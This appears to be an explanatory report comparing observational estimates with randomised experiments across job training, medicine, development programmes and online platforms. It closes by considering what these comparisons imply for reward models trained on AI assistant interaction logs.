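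Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, using each method to estimate the programme's "effect" on 1975 earnings, which predate the programme. The experimental estimate was near zero, as it should be. Every observational method produced a large negative estimate, even with the CPS comparison group, which had worked well in the main analysis. The placebo test has to leave 1975 earnings out of the adjustment, and adjusting for them may be what made the main estimate accurate, so the test doesn't prove that the main estimate was right by luck. But an analyst with only the observational data would have had little reason to trust that estimate. Imbens and Xu consider the CPS estimate's agreement with the experiment an outlier among the comparisons they tried.

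Even that match held only for the average effect across trainees. Imbens and Xu also estimated the effect for each trainee's combination of age, schooling, earnings and other characteristics. These estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data and from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the untrimmed CPS data, where more than a quarter were negative. Trimming brought the two sets closer together, though the observational estimates remained more spread out.

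Imbens and Xu's example of a dataset that passes its placebo test is a survey of people who played the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s. Winners of large and small prizes differed somewhat, perhaps because some bought more tickets or were more likely to answer the survey. But the data included six years of earnings from before the win, which probably captured most of what mattered about each person.

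### Which designs came closest

One training programme can't show how often observational methods work, so Zurovac and colleagues pooled 39 within-study comparisons. Of these, 24 concerned school achievement and nine concerned job training, with the rest in areas such as welfare and health. The researchers sorted the observational estimates by whether they used three elements:

- a pretest, meaning a measure of the outcome from before the programme, such as last year's test score;
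- a local comparison group, which for schools meant pupils in the same district;
- rich covariates, meaning recorded facts of at least four kinds, such as demographics, education, income and location.

An estimate can use any combination of these, which makes eight designs. The table gives Zurovac and colleagues' Bayesian estimate of the probability that each design's bias is within 0.10 standard deviations, the limit they set for practical purposes.

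| Design | One estimate (%) | Average for one outcome (%) | Average for one study (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 17 | 26 | 29 |
| Rich covariates | 24 | 37 | 42 |
| Local group | 28 | 38 | 43 |
| Local group and rich covariates | 35 | 47 | 54 |
| Pretest | 39 | 55 | 67 |
| Pretest and rich covariates | 43 | 61 | 74 |
| Pretest and local group | 49 | 64 | 77 |
| All three | 59 | 69 | 83 |

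The range of 59% to 83% in Zurovac and colleagues' abstract covers only the best of the eight designs. The rate varies because a single estimate, often for one subgroup or one test, is less reliable than the average of all the estimates in a study. Zurovac and colleagues prefer the middle column because single estimates contain a lot of random error, while averaging a whole study could cancel real biases that point in opposite directions. But the first column applies to a decision-maker who has only one estimate for one subgroup.

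A second, non-Bayesian analysis gave the best design much higher probabilities, from 86% to 100%, and gave the design with none of the elements 8% to 10%. It treated each design separately, whereas the Bayesian analysis pooled information across designs and allowed for more uncertainty about future studies. The raw results for the best design are encouraging, with bias across 17 outcomes ranging from −0.12 to 0.09 standard deviations, compared with −2.10 to 0.19 for the design with none of the elements.

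The pretest seems to be the most valuable element. In the Bayesian analysis, a pretest alone did better than a local comparison group and rich covariates together. A past outcome reflects motivation, health, family circumstances and other things nobody recorded, provided they affected the outcome the same way before the programme as after it. But this comparison of designs is itself observational, because the estimates for each design came from different studies. Pretests may also look especially good here because most of the studies concern schools, where last year's score predicts this year's well.

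Observational estimates have also come close to experimental ones when analysts knew exactly how people were selected for a programme. *Can Non-Randomised Studies of Interventions Provide Unbiased Effect Estimates?* (Waddington, Villar and Valentine, 2023) reviewed 600 comparisons between the two from social programmes in poorer countries. Some programmes admit everyone on one side of a cut-off score, such as a level of poverty. People just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so analysts can compare them almost as if they had been assigned at random. This design, called regression discontinuity, had an average error of about zero, even when overestimates and underestimates were not allowed to cancel out. Its estimates apply only to people near the cut-off. Earlier research cited in the review found that education studies rarely reproduced the experimental result when they adjusted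 only for demographics.

### Imitating trials with medical records

Medical researchers use target trial emulation to avoid errors that statistical adjustment cannot fix. They write down the protocol of a randomised trial, including who is eligible, which treatments it compares, when follow-up starts and what counts as the outcome. They then apply that protocol as closely as they can to insurance claims or health records.

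This helps analysts avoid timing errors. Suppose an analyst studies a drug for heart-attack patients and counts as treated anyone who fills a prescription within a year. Patients who die in the first week have no time to fill one, so they all count as untreated, and a useless drug appears to save lives. Researchers call this immortal time bias. In one Swedish study, an emulation of a trial about when to start dialysis gave results consistent with the trial, while analyses with such timing errors reversed the association.

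The best-known project of this kind, RCT-DUPLICATE, emulated 32 drug trials using three American insurance claims databases. The correlation between the emulated and actual effects was 0.82 across all the trials and 0.93 across the 16 that the data allowed the team to emulate most closely. The second figure is less convincing because the team decided afterwards which emulations counted as close.

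A wider review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, *BMJ*, May 2026), found 106 pairs of one emulation and one trial, nearly all about drugs. It compared results by dividing the effect in the emulation by the effect in the trial. For example, if the death rate under a treatment is 0.80 times the rate under the alternative in the trial, and 0.88 times in the emulation, the ratio is 0.88/0.80, or 1.10.

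| | All 106 pairs | 62 close emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between emulation and trial | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Difference no larger than chance would explain | 79% | 87% |
| Emulation inside the trial's 95% confidence interval | 69% | 79% |
| Same direction and statistical significance | 50% | 58% |

Across all pairs, the average ratio was 0.97, with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.03, so the emulations' estimates were neither too high nor too low on average. Wang and colleagues took their definition of a close emulation from RCT-DUPLICATE instead of fitting one to their own results, so their figure of 0.83 is better evidence that closeness matters. That evidence is only partly independent, though, because 29 of the 106 pairs come from RCT-DUPLICATE.

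A trial and its emulation may differ partly because they measure different effects, not only because of bias. A trial may require patients to stop a drug they already take, which doctors wouldn't normally ask. A drug may also take years to work, and patients in ordinary care often stop taking it before then. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, examined 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs and measured their disagreement on a scale where 1 means no more disagreement than expected by chance. The score was 1.90, but it fell to 1.003 after the researchers accounted for stopped drugs, delayed effects and treatments that began in hospital.

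That would mean confounding caused little bias in these studies, but Heyard and colleagues chose the three factors from 1,024 possible combinations using only 29 pairs, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. Wang and colleagues tried something similar with 106 pairs. Their final model, which included delayed effects, hospital treatment and differences in the proportion of men and women, explained only about 10% of the variation. Some of the rest must be chance, but three design differences evidently do not explain most disagreements in general.

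### Small average errors and large individual ones

Observational and trial estimates are often close on average. In *How similar are estimates of treatment effectiveness*, Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, combined reviews that covered 2,869 trials and 3,924 observational studies. It found an average ratio of 1.08 between trial and observational results, but had little confidence in the figure because many of the reviews had weaknesses. Even with a perfectly measured average, we could infer little about the accuracy of a single study.

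In Wang and colleagues' data, errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. In 43 of the 106 pairs, the emulation missed the trial's estimate by 20% or more. Emulations were too low for blood clots in the veins, with an average ratio of 0.76, and too high for respiratory outcomes, at 1.20. Adding more pairs would narrow the confidence interval around the overall average of 0.97 but would not make individual emulations more accurate.

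Bernard, Bryan and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?*, used 44 trials of development programmes to measure how much observational estimates differed from experimental ones. In many of these trials, the organisers offered a programme to a random group and only some of those people took it up. The researchers made observational estimates by comparing people who accepted the offer with people in the same group who declined it, adjusting for recorded differences.

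The experimental estimate came from the random offer. Suppose half of the people offered the programme accept, and average income is $20 higher among everyone offered it than among those who were not. If the offer affects only those who accept, the programme must have raised their incomes by an average of $40. The experimental and observational estimates then cover the same people and use the same survey, which LaLonde could not arrange.

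Bernard and colleagues' best method, a form of machine learning, had an average bias of −0.047 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. The standard deviation of the bias across studies was 0.161. If biases follow a bell curve with that average and spread, only about 45% of observational estimates fall within 0.10 standard deviations of the truth, and nearly a quarter miss by more than 0.20, which is a large effect for a health programme.

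A known bias would be harmless, because an analyst could subtract it. The difficulty is that nobody knows the size or direction of the bias in a new study. Bernard and colleagues therefore add it to the usual standard error:

effective standard error = √(sampling error² + uncertainty about the average bias² + spread of the bias²)

With unlimited data, the sampling error disappears and the remaining error is √(0.035² + 0.161²), or 0.165. A 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.32 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. A randomised trial in which everyone took the assigned treatment would match that precision with only 148 participants. If a quarter of people took up the programme, the trial would need about 2,400.

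Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for the spread of the bias. In Bernard and colleagues' data, ordinary 95% intervals contained the experimental result only 70% of the time. Their wider intervals, which account for that spread, contained it 94% of the time, but the share of observational estimates that counted as statistically significant fell from 23% to about 4%.

A company with millions of interaction records can detect very small differences between responses, but a modest bias can create or reverse differences that small. The figure of 0.161 comes from development programmes. The equivalent for a chatbot could be larger or smaller, and the company would need to run its own experiments to find out.

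### How far to trust the record

Most of the researchers in these studies knew the experimental result before they began. In all 49 of the studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, researchers emulated the trial after its results were public, and only 17 had a public protocol or registration. An analyst who can see the trial's result may keep adjusting the analysis until the estimate matches it, without intending to cheat. Waddington and colleagues mention one team that guarded against this by covering the results in the original articles with Post-it notes until their own analysis was complete. Bernard and colleagues used automatic methods that left them few choices.

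A different review, which Wang and colleagues cite, covered 16 comparisons in which the observational study came out before the trial, so there was no benchmark to aim at. The observational studies markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment, with an average ratio of 1.31 for deaths. These were not explicit emulations, so weaker designs may account for some of the error. Even so, the comparisons are relevant in practice, because people turn to observational data when they don't yet have an experiment.

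The choice of cases probably also makes observational methods look more accurate than they are. The RCT-DUPLICATE team picked trials that looked feasible to emulate with claims data, meaning the data recorded the treatment, outcome and entry criteria. Many questions would not have met that requirement. Zurovac and colleagues used whatever comparisons they could find, and their 39 studies relied on only 25 experimental datasets.

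Other weaknesses in these comparisons make observational methods look worse than they are. In two emulations that used records of American veterans, 98.8% of the patients were men, compared with 66% in the trial. A treatment might work differently in those two populations, so different results don't necessarily mean the adjustment failed. LaLonde's survey groups differed from the trainees in how they came to be in the study, but also in where they lived and how researchers had measured their earnings.

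The benchmarks are uncertain too. LaLonde's $886 benchmark had a standard error of $476, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −$47 to $1,819. The experiment alone could not rule out that the programme had no effect on men's earnings. Estimates of −$8,000 were clearly wrong, but an estimate of $200 or $1,700 might have been closer to the truth than the benchmark.

Chance also limits how often two good experiments agree. If each has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both detect it 64% of the time and both miss it 4% of the time, so their results agree only 68% of the time. The 50% agreement on direction and significance in Wang and colleagues' review looks less damning when compared with 68% instead of 100%. Sampling error can't explain Bernard and colleagues' result, because their estimate of the spread excludes it.

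The job-training analyses adjusted for about ten facts per person. Zurovac and colleagues acknowledge that exceptionally large and varied datasets, such as Scandinavian population registers or Facebook's records, might come closer to capturing everything that matters. Researchers have since tested this possibility in online advertising.

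## How often behaviour logs matched experiments and deliberate judgments on online platforms

Online platforms record far more about each person than researchers in job training, education or medicine usually could, and they can run experiments on millions of people at once. Researchers have checked their behaviour logs against the results of such experiments and against people's considered judgments.

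### Facebook's advertising experiments

Facebook lets advertisers test a campaign by randomly dividing its audience into a test group that may see the ad and a control group that cannot. When the ad would have appeared on a control user's page, Facebook shows the runner-up instead. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 of these experiments, which began between November 2019 and March 2020, to check observational methods. The median experiment covered about 7.4 million users. Many advertisers measured several outcomes, which gave 1,673 results to compare.

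In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw the ad. Gordon and colleagues ignored the control groups and compared test users who saw the ad with test users who did not, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to. They adjusted for more than 5,000 facts about users, including their age, interests, recent activity, up to a month of earlier dealings with the advertiser, and Facebook's own prediction of how likely they were to respond to the ad.

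They expressed the effect of an ad as its lift:

lift = (purchase rate with the ad − purchase rate without it) / purchase rate without it

If 1.05% of the people who saw the ad bought the product and 1.00% of them would have bought it anyway, the lift is 5%. The experiment estimates the second rate from the control group, whereas the observational methods have to infer it from users who happened not to see the ad.

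Gordon and colleagues tried two methods. For matching, they sorted users into 100 groups by each user's likelihood of seeing the ad and compared users within each group. For double machine learning, a form of doubly robust estimation, they used neural networks to predict who would see the ad and who would respond.

| Median across results | Early steps, such as viewing a page | Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | Final steps, such as buying |
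|---|---|---|---|
| True lift | 29% | 18% | 5% |
| Lift estimated by matching | 173% | 176% | 64% |
| Lift estimated by double machine learning | 83% | 58% | 24% |
| Error of matching (percentage points) | 128 | 152 | 56 |
| Error of double machine learning (percentage points) | 115 | 103 | 57 |

The errors are larger than the gaps between the median lifts because they are measured by size alone, so overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out. Chance does not explain them, since even double machine learning gave an estimate significantly different from the experiment's in 75% of the 1,673 results. This method came closer to the truth than a raw comparison about four times out of five, but the raw comparisons were so far off that large errors remained after adjustment.

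Gordon and colleagues point out that an advertiser might make the right decision with a biased estimate. An advertiser choosing between two campaigns, for instance, only needs to know which works better. The estimates tended to be higher where the true lift was higher for early steps such as page views, but mostly not for purchases and other final steps. When Gordon and colleagues sorted the results for final steps into ten groups by true lift, the median true lift rose steadily from −1% in the lowest group to 29% in the eighth. The median estimates from double machine learning for the same eight groups ranged from −7% to 29%, in no clear order.

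Both methods worked better for campaigns seeking new customers than for campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They also worked better when few people would have bought without the ad, which leaves less room for a misleading difference between people who did and did not see it. The errors were still large in these cases.

### Links that friends shared

Observational methods did much better in an earlier Facebook study, *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017), which estimated how much more likely people are to share a link after seeing a friend share it. A raw comparison overstates this effect because friends have similar interests and often find the same articles independently.

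Facebook randomly selected a small sample of user-link pairs and hid friends' posts sharing the link from the user in each pair. Users who saw a friend's post went on to share the link 0.130% of the time, compared with 0.019% for users who would have seen a post if the experiment hadn't hidden it. Seeing the post made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the randomised control group with 677 million observations of users who had not seen a friend share the link. They adjusted for different sets of variables and compared the results with those of the experiment.

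| Facts used in the adjustment | Estimated increase in sharing | Overestimate | Bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 times | 320% | – |
| Age and gender | 22.4 times | 231% | 28% |
| Age, gender and general activity on Facebook | 20.0 times | 195% | 39% |
| The above, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 times | 71% | 78% |
| Age, gender and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 times | 31% | 90% |
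| All of these facts | 7.4 times | just under 10% | 97% |

Adjusting for one variable, the number of links the user had shared from the same website in the previous six months, brought the estimate closer to the experimental one than adjusting for thousands of variables about other websites. That variable served much the same purpose as a pretest in the studies of schooling. With all the variables included, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one.

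The method depends on adjusting for people's past behaviour. For the fifth of websites that were least popular before the study, all the observational estimates were badly biased and adjustment made little difference, because hardly anyone had previously shared links from those sites. Eckles and Bakshy therefore warn against relying on such estimates for rare or new behaviour.

### Netflix's recorded probabilities

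Staff at Netflix put together some of the rows of titles on the homepage by hand, and they wanted to know how much viewing each row adds without running an A/B test for every one. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, September 2026) describes how the company estimates this from its logs without having to guess why users saw what they saw.

Part of Netflix's recommendation system deliberately varies what users see and records the probability of each choice when it makes it. The analysis uses these recorded probabilities, or propensities, instead of estimating them afterwards from data about users. A row can appear at several positions, so the analysts combine its probabilities across them. If a row has a 10% chance of appearing at each of five positions, provided it has not already appeared higher up, its chance of appearing somewhere is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

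Let T be 1 if a session included the row and 0 if it did not, let r be the user's engagement, and let π be the recorded probability that the row would appear. The estimated effect of the row is

Σ(T × r/π) / Σ(T/π) − Σ((1 − T) × r/(1 − π)) / Σ((1 − T)/(1 − π))

Suppose a row of documentaries has no effect on viewing. Netflix includes it in 80% of sessions by documentary fans and 20% of sessions by other users. Fans watch something in 60% of their sessions and other users in 30%. With 1,000 sessions from each group, users watch something in 54% of sessions with the row and 36% of sessions without it, so the row seems to add 18 percentage points. The formula gives 45% for both, which correctly implies no effect. The analyst doesn't need to know who the documentary fans are, because the recorded probabilities already reflect any information about users that the system used to decide when to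 show the row.

Guo and colleagues checked the method's estimates against 11 A/B tests in which Netflix had removed rows from the homepage. The R² between the estimates and the test results was 0.82. This is good evidence that the estimates track real effects, though 11 tests are few. R² in a comparison like this usually measures how closely the paired numbers fall along a straight line, so the estimates could all be double the measured effects and still have a high R². Guo and colleagues also tried several formulas before choosing this one. If they chose it partly for its fit with these tests, it would probably fit new tests less well.

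Meta has made a similar check on a chatbot, comparing predicted hearts with hearts in live tests.

### Why the results differ

Facebook's ads went to people for reasons that also affected what they bought. To see an ad, a user has to visit Facebook during the campaign, and people who spend more time online also tend to buy more online. The ad then has to win an auction that depends on the advertiser's bid, the ad's quality and Facebook's prediction of whether the user will respond. These predictions and the set of competing advertisers change throughout the campaign.

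The log contained facts about the users but not the details of each auction. Storing those details would be very expensive, since Facebook runs billions of auctions a day and each involves hundreds of pieces of data. Some of the variation in who saw an ad was effectively random. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a user who misses an ad while hiking with poor internet access. But analysts could not tell from the log which missed ads were due to chance. Gordon and colleagues call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". They cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built a separate bidding system that kept detailed records of each bid. The study's observational estimates closely matched an experiment.

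Confounding was easier to remove in the study of shared links. Whether users saw a link depended heavily on their friends' interests, and a user's own sharing history is a good indicator of the interests they have in common with those friends. Adjusting for past behaviour is not always enough, though, because the advertising study did this too and confounding remained.

Merkov and colleagues describe how a company can also lose the benefit of a complete record by splitting prediction between teams. One team predicts clicks and another predicts purchases after a click, each using different facts about users. The system uses both predictions to choose what to show, so each team's model leaves out facts that influenced what users saw.

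An adjustment that is accurate enough to measure a large effect well can also be nearly useless for measuring a small one. In the study of links, the best adjustment estimated that users would share a link 0.0175% of the time without seeing a friend's post, while the experimental figure was 0.0192%. That estimate was 9% too low, but the true effect was so large that the error only changed the estimated increase in sharing from 6.8 times to 7.4 times. If an ad truly raises purchases by 5%, underestimating the purchase rate without the ad by the same 9% would make the increase look like 15%.

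The adjustments themselves were also less accurate for ads. By a rough estimate from the median lifts, double machine learning underestimated the rate without the ad by about 15% for final steps and 30% for early ones. Netflix's paper does not report the size of its rows' effects, so it's unclear how well recorded probabilities would work for an effect as small as that of a typical ad on purchases.

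### Ratings of songs that users did not choose

All three comparisons took behaviour as the outcome. Other researchers have compared logs with judgments that people gave on request.

In 2006, listeners to Yahoo's internet radio service, LaunchCast, could give songs one to five stars. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) asked listeners to rate ten more songs, drawn at random from a list of 1,000, and compared these ratings with those that 5,400 of the same people had volunteered for songs on the list.

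Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer for the random songs. One reason is that LaunchCast used people's ratings to decide what to play, so listeners mostly heard music they were likely to enjoy. They also chose which songs to rate. In a survey, 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

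The study's 35,786 participants included about 1,700 cases of someone rating the same song both in ordinary use and on request. The two ratings mostly agreed, so volunteered ratings had good construct validity, meaning that they were a good measure of what people thought of the songs they rated. The error came from severe selection bias in which songs people rated.

Marlin and colleagues reduced the error by adding a model of how ratings go missing, in which the chance that someone rates a song depends on how much they like it. This significantly improved predictions for the random songs. They needed those songs to measure the improvement properly, because the usual test uses held-back volunteered ratings, which are as unrepresentative as the ones used for training.

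*Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) used the Yahoo data to compare models trained and tested on volunteered ratings with models trained and tested on random ones. Prediction errors were lower for the random ratings, even though there were far fewer of them. The random ratings may have been easier to predict because few of them were high, so the lower errors don't necessarily mean that the models learned more from random data.

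### Search results that experts rated

A click reflects a person's judgment less directly than a star rating does, because people click on a search result before reading the page. The Chinese search company Baidu has released records of 1.2 billion searches from April 2022, together with expert ratings of results for about 7,000 queries. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) used this dataset to test whether models trained on clicks rank results as experts would, and whether correcting for a result's position on the page helps.

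The experts rated results from 0 to 4. Hager and colleagues scored each ranking by discounted cumulative gain, which adds up the relevance of the top ten results and gives less weight to lower positions. Random order scored 6.69. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that mainly counts how often a query's words appear in a page, scored 9.54, higher than any click-trained model in the study.

| Model trained on clicks | Without correction | With the best correction tested |
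|---|---|---|
| Small model, each result considered alone | 7.55 | 7.66 |
| Small model, results on a page compared | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Small model, trained with LambdaRank (a standard ranking method) | 8.23 | 8.22 |
| Language model, each result considered alone | 7.25 | 7.46 |
| Language model, results on a page compared | 8.48 | 7.80 |

Correcting for position never raised scores by more than about 0.2 points, and it lowered the best model's score by 0.68 points. The choice of training method mattered more than this correction. When Hager and colleagues gave small models the BM25 score as an input, training them on clicks still produced worse rankings than BM25 alone, with a best score of 7.81.

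The corrections captured a real effect of position on clicks. Four ways of estimating that effect gave similar answers, and among models that predicted clicks, the corrected ones were more accurate than the uncorrected ones. But better click predictions did not lead to rankings that experts preferred.

Later work has not changed these findings much. *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Mao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) corrected for factors besides position, including the height of each result on the screen and whether it contained a video. The method started from the language model that Baidu had released with the data and raised the score from 6.17 to 6.41, but both scores are below what Hager and colleagues got from a random order. *RewardRank* (2025) reached 8.42 by training on whether users clicked anything on a page, which beats the LambdaRank model but not BM25 or even the uncorrected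 language model. Some teams in public competitions reported much better results than Baidu's original models, but they combined several techniques, so their scores don't show whether correction helped.

BM25's lead partly reflects how Baidu built the test. The click-trained models learned from the top ten results, which the search engine had already selected as relevant. The experts also rated pages drawn from the top 1,000, many of them presumably much less relevant. Matching words is a good way to reject such pages, and the click-trained models' training data included few of them. Only 13% of the test queries appeared in the click data. The test's design is a weaker explanation for why correction failed, since the corrected and uncorrected models were given the same test. A more likely reason is that position and relevance are closely correlated in a search engine that works well, as *Can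 LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) notes, which makes their effects on clicks hard to separate.

The experts may also be wrong about what searchers want, so their disagreement with the clicks does not show that the clicks are wrong. Hager and colleagues raise the possibility that experts misjudge searchers, because a search may be personal and part of a longer series. Someone who types the name of a film may want tonight's showings, while an expert who sees only the query may prefer a detailed article about the film. Experts who judge how well a page matches a query might even favour pages that repeat its words, which is what BM25 measures.

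A searcher may click on an appealing title and find the page useless, so clicks alone don't show which ranking serves people better. Finding that out would require asking the searchers, or randomly giving them different rankings and recording whether they found what they needed. The Baidu data include how long people stayed on a page and whether they returned to the results, but Hager and colleagues used only clicks and positions.

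### What Twitter users said they wanted

Asking users about their own feeds avoids the problem of experts misjudging users. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. At the time, Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, reposting or lingering for at least two minutes.

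A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user. For comparison, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see more like them.

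The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24. They made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose.

Twitter's randomised experiments had found that this algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. For political tweets, at least, the mismatch between the algorithm's ranking and users' judgments therefore comes from what the platform chose to measure, not from confounding.

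The users' survey answers are an imperfect standard, because people may present themselves as more high-minded than they are. Readers also reported more happiness, as well as more anger, sadness and anxiety, after reading the algorithm's choices. The researchers had expected the algorithm to leave people happier and less upset, because platforms test their rankings partly on whether users come back.

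Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets that each user said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the feed Twitter's algorithm produced. But it may have shown people more of the political views they already held.

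## What this record predicts for reward models trained on logs, and the direct tests so far

In the earlier comparisons, observational estimates came closest to experiments when analysts knew how people had been assigned to treatments, could compare similar people, and had a past measure of the outcome. An assistant's log meets these conditions for some comparisons but not for others. The middle column below covers comparisons between responses that one model could have given to the same context. The context is everything the model reads before it answers, including the prompt, earlier messages and hidden instructions. The last column covers comparisons across models or users.

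| Condition | One model, one context | Different models or users |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded assignment | Yes, if the company logs the whole context and the sampling settings | Only for choices that software makes |
| Overlap | Good for short replies, poor for long ones | Poor where a user's plan or task decides the model |
| Past outcomes | Not needed | Yes, for returning users |
| Local comparison | Built in | Yes, within one user's requests |
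| Rich covariates | Not needed beyond the context | Yes, but motives are missing |
| Well-measured outcome | No | No |

### One model's responses to one context are random

An assistant writes a response one token at a time. At each step, the language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random using those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response. A company that stores these probabilities has an exact propensity for every response in its log, much as Netflix has for the rows on its homepage.

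Within a single context, answer length depends only on the random draw. Unlogged facts about the user, such as whether they are in a hurry, cannot affect it, so there is no confounding to correct.

Apart from greetings and very common questions, the same context rarely occurs twice, so an analyst has to combine different contexts without bringing the confounding back. The company can do this by running the model again. In the earlier example, programmers copy half of their answers and get long ones 80% of the time, while other users copy a tenth and get long ones 20% of the time. For each request, the company could have the model write 100 more answers that nobody sees and calculate the share that are long. It would then subtract that share from 1 if the user's actual answer was long, or from 0 if it was short. A long answer would count as +0.2 for a programmer and +0.8 for another user,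 and a short one as −0.8 and −0.2.

Adding up these values over the copied answers gives the following totals:

programmers: 400 × 0.2 − 100 × 0.8 = 0

other users: 20 × 0.8 − 80 × 0.2 = 0

The raw log showed a gap of 24 percentage points, but this calculation correctly gives no effect, even if the analyst doesn't know who is a programmer. It is a simple form of double machine learning, which Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues recommend for such problems in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (2026). Usually the analyst has to predict the treatment from the context, as in the study of Facebook's ads, but the owner of a language model can measure the treatment's expected value.

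The calculation depends on chance variation within each request. If the model always wrote long answers to some prompts and short answers to others, every difference would be zero and the log would contain no evidence about length. The same would happen if the company set its software to pick the most probable token every time.

The log also has to be complete, including the full context, which may include notes about the user from past conversations, documents the assistant looked up, and instructions that differ between versions of the app. If a safety filter replaces some drafts, the logged probabilities no longer describe what users saw. When a user asks for a second answer, the new one is again a random draw, but its readers are people who wanted something other than the first, so the company should compare second answers only with other second answers.

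### Long texts leave little overlap

Chance variation also produces only a narrow range of responses. If a model nearly always answers a certain kind of question with bullet points, its log contains almost no evidence of how users would react to prose.

The problem becomes extreme when a company wants to use an old model's log to evaluate a new model. In principle, it can weight each logged response by the probability that the new model would have written it, divided by the probability that the old one would have. Suppose that at every step two tokens are possible. The old model gives each a probability of 50%, and the new model gives one 60% and the other 40%. The weight for a single token is then 1.2 or 0.8, and the average squared weight under the old model is

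0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.04

For a response of T tokens, the average squared weight is 1.04^T. It takes roughly that many logged responses to match the information in one fresh response from the new model. The number is 1.5 for 10 tokens, 50 for 100 tokens and about 330 million for 500 tokens (about a page of text). *VESPO* (2026) confirms that the variance of such weights grows exponentially with length.

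Real models can differ by more than this. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compares the probabilities a model gives to responses to competition mathematics problems with and without feedback on a first attempt in its context. For a typical token, the two probabilities differed by about 14%. Over whole responses, the average logarithm of their ratio was 142, which corresponds to a factor of about 10⁶², too large for an interaction log of any size to make up for.

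*Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to weight each token separately. This makes the results more stable but only approximate.

Reward models avoid these weights because they don't need the same text to appear twice. They learn which features of a response go with a good reaction and apply that to new texts. Overlap still matters, but for combinations of features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much this overlap matters using UltraFeedback, whose responses have separate scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They computed each preference from a combined score that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They then trained reward models on sets of response pairs that differed in how strongly the two qualities were correlated.

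| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on similar pairs (%) | Accuracy on pairs with a negative correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3 | 64.5 |
| 0.3 | 68.3 | 62.0 |
| 0.6 | 67.8 | 59.7 |
| 0.9 | 67.6 | 57.8 |

A formula produced every label, so user characteristics could not have confounded them. The losses in the last column occur because the reward model has difficulty telling apart two qualities that usually occur together. The correlation between them is 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback dataset, so the row for 0.6 is the realistic one. The middle column hardly changes, so a company testing its reward model on held-out entries from the same log would see little sign of the problem. It would appear later, when training pushes the assistant towards responses unlike those in the log, such as ones that follow instructions closely but are false.

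Overlap can disappear if people's aims determine what they ask. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. When each group rated only its own kind of prompt, three types of reward model all scored just under 55%, close to guessing, at predicting each group's judgments on the other group's prompts. Accuracy improved as the groups' prompts were mixed. The reward models also received each rater's aim as an input, which a log of ordinary use doesn't record.

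### Users and software choose the model for a reason

Companies often want to know which of two models users prefer. The randomness of sampling does not help with this, because something other than chance decided which model answered. In ChatGPT, users can choose how long the assistant thinks, and the models on offer depend on their subscription and workspace, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, software called a router sent each request to a faster or slower model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and what the user seemed to want. OpenAI trained the router partly on when users switched models. With GPT-5.5, earlier in 2026, users could turn automatic switching on or off.

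Frauen and colleagues warn that if a router sends harder requests to the larger model, that model can look worse than it is. Suppose a large model satisfies users on 50% of hard requests and 90% of easy ones, while a small model satisfies them on 40% and 85%. The router sends the large model 800 of 1,000 hard requests and 200 of 1,000 easy ones, and the small model answers the rest. Users are then satisfied with 58% of the large model's answers and 76% of the small model's, so the large model appears 18 points worse even though it is better on both kinds of request.

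If the router chooses partly at random and records the probabilities, the company can correct for this as Netflix does. When users choose the model themselves, no such probabilities are recorded. Someone who selects a slower model for an important contract may also read the answer more critically. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) starts from the problem that the same facts about users can influence both which model they use and how they judge it.

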